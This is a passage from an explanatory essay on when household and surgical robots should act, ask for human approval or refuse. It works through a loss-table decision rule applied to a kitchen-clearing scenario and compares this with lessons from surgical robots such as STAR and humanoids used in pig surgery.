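A robot should get approval before an action if nobody could see an error as it happened, as with cuts near a buried tumour. But approval protects people only if the person giving it knows something the robot doesn't. A surgeon may know little more than the kidney robot about what lies below the surface, while a homeowner often knows much more than a household robot about which papers matter or which food is for tomorrow's guests. Advance approval may therefore work better in a home than in surgery for questions of ownership and preference. It works badly for hidden physical facts, such as whether a wire is live,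 because the owner can't see those either.

### From the laboratory to the home

When STAR's developers moved from artificial bowel to live pigs, they added an approval step before the needle fired. Developers of general-purpose robots have at least as much reason to be more cautious when their robots leave the laboratory, because the robots' success rates drop sharply on new tasks.

People will take the extra approvals seriously only if there are few of them. STAR's operator had one task and around 20 stitches to approve. A household that received 20 requests in one morning would soon behave like the software testers, so it would make more sense to start by permitting fewer jobs than by asking more questions about each one.

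Designers also need a rule for removing approvals later. Anthropic removed approvals after comparing its automated check with what users actually caught, which is a better standard than what an ideal user would catch. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. For a robot, the comparison would have to come from real homes, because a good record in the laboratory's kitchen is weak evidence of how the robot will perform in other kitchens.

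### A humanoid body and a surgeon's judgement

Surgeons steered the humanoid robots used in gallbladder operations on pigs in July 2026, so the operations don't show that general-purpose robots can already perform surgery on their own. The humanoids have a head and arms and take up much less room than ordinary surgical robots. Two of them completed one of the operations together, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), though Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, describes the second robot's part as brief.

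Ryan Broderick, the surgeon at the console, told Cockerill about noticeable delays and a need to recalibrate during the operations. The team quickly stopped minor bleeding in one of them. Broderick's colleague Shanglei Liu said the project had taken nine months from conception to surgery, compared with decades for the first surgical robots, and expected progress to stay fast.

That impressive speed applies to the hardware. A surgeon decided which tube was the duct and when to cut it, so the operations provide no evidence on whether a humanoid could make those decisions or would ask for help when it should. The robot in Jia and colleagues' experiments does make its own decisions, but only about which supplies to bring and when. A general-purpose body has now taken part in real surgery under human control, and a general-purpose planner has helped in mock surgery, but together these results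 don't show that a general-purpose robot could make its own decisions in real surgery.

The distinction between autonomous and human-controlled robots also matters outside hospitals. If a company demonstrates a humanoid that folds shirts well, a buyer should ask whether a person was controlling it.

### What a kitchen lacks

An operation has named steps in a mostly fixed order, so designers can have the robot ask a question at a particular step. A household task such as clearing the kitchen has no fixed order, and two people in the same home may disagree about when it is finished.

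Surgical teams also prepare the workspace for the robot. SRT-H, for example, started only after people had selected and dissected the gallbladder. A home robot has to work with objects wherever people have left them.

In the operating room, an expert attends to one patient and can take over with ordinary instruments. The person at home with a general-purpose robot may be asleep, busy or too young to supervise it. A company could provide remote supervisors, but a supervisor watching 30 homes would need time to understand each request and might have less information about the household than the robot has.

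Operating teams also tolerate long delays. STAR took more than twice as long as a surgeon in live pigs, and its developers could reasonably accept that. But people will probably clear a table themselves if their robot takes twice as long as they would and asks a question during two tasks out of three.

A robot in a kitchen has one important advantage over a surgical robot, because it can usually leave something alone while it waits for an answer. If it is unsure what to do with an unopened letter, it can leave the letter on the counter until someone replies that evening, whereas a surgical team can't leave a patient partway through an operation for that long.

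### Four things on a kitchen counter

Suppose someone tells a home robot to clear the kitchen and goes upstairs. The robot finds a spill, a full glass, some old medicines and an old cable that a note asks it to cut up for the bin. To decide whether to act, ask or refuse, it could use a rule from Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, which starts from a table of how bad each response would be:

| Response | The instruction is clear | It is ambiguous | It is impossible | It is unsafe |
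|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates how likely each column is and picks the response with the lowest expected loss. If the only doubt is whether the action is unsafe, and *p* is the probability that it is fine, the expected losses are:

Act: 20(1 − *p*)

Ask: *p* + 2(1 − *p*)

Refuse: 4*p*

The robot should therefore act if *p* is above about 95 per cent, refuse if it is below 40 per cent, and ask in between. If the only doubt is what the person meant, it should act above 83 per cent and otherwise ask. In Derner's tests on household instructions, an agent using the rule had less than half the average loss of an unguarded agent or one given a simple prompt. Across all the tests, it executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. The tests used written descriptions, so no robot had to recognize a spill. The probabilities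 below are invented.

The robot should wipe up the spill if it is 97 per cent sure the liquid is harmless, for example because a carton of milk is lying next to it. An open bottle of drain cleaner nearby might reduce its confidence to 80 per cent, in which case it should ask. It can't identify the liquid by smell, one of the abilities that Yeke and colleagues assume a robot lacks.

The robot has to decide separately whether to move the full glass and whether to empty it. It can carry the glass to the sink without asking, provided it first lifts it a little to test its grip and then moves slowly. Pouring the water out can't be undone, and a glass of water sometimes contains somebody's contact lenses. If the robot is 80 per cent sure that the owner has finished with the glass, the rule favours asking before it pours, but the robot can avoid both the question and the risk by leaving the glass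 beside the sink.

The robot should get the owner's approval before throwing away any of the medicines. The date on a box doesn't show whether someone still relies on the tablets, and a mistake might go unnoticed until that person needed one. Approval is useful here because the owner knows whether the tablets are still needed. The robot should show the owner a photograph of the boxes, because a description such as "some old painkillers" would be its own interpretation.

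The rule and the surgical lessons lead to different decisions about the cable. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that the cable is dead, under the rule it should ask the owner. The same holds if the loss from an unsafe action rises from 20 to 100, which only raises the threshold for acting to about 99 per cent. But the owner can't tell by looking whether the cable is live, so a quick "yes" would add almost nothing. The robot should refuse to cut until it can see both ends unplugged, and it can ask the owner to unplug them. If the cable disappears into a wall, the robot should refuse and suggest an electrician.

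Experience from surgery doesn't settle several questions about this kitchen. In a hospital, the patient has consented and a named surgeon is in charge before the operation starts. In the kitchen, the medicines may belong to a flatmate, and nobody has settled whose approval counts. The owner may also insist that the robot cut the cable anyway, and Derner's table reflects this risk by assigning a loss of 2 to asking about something unsafe. Surgical experience also can't be used to determine the value of a chipped mug that belonged to somebody's grandmother.

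Asking for approval can itself be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi give their highest grade to disclosing information to outsiders, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. If the robot sends its photograph of the medicines to a remote supervisor, a stranger learns something about the family's health before anyone decides whether to throw the boxes away.
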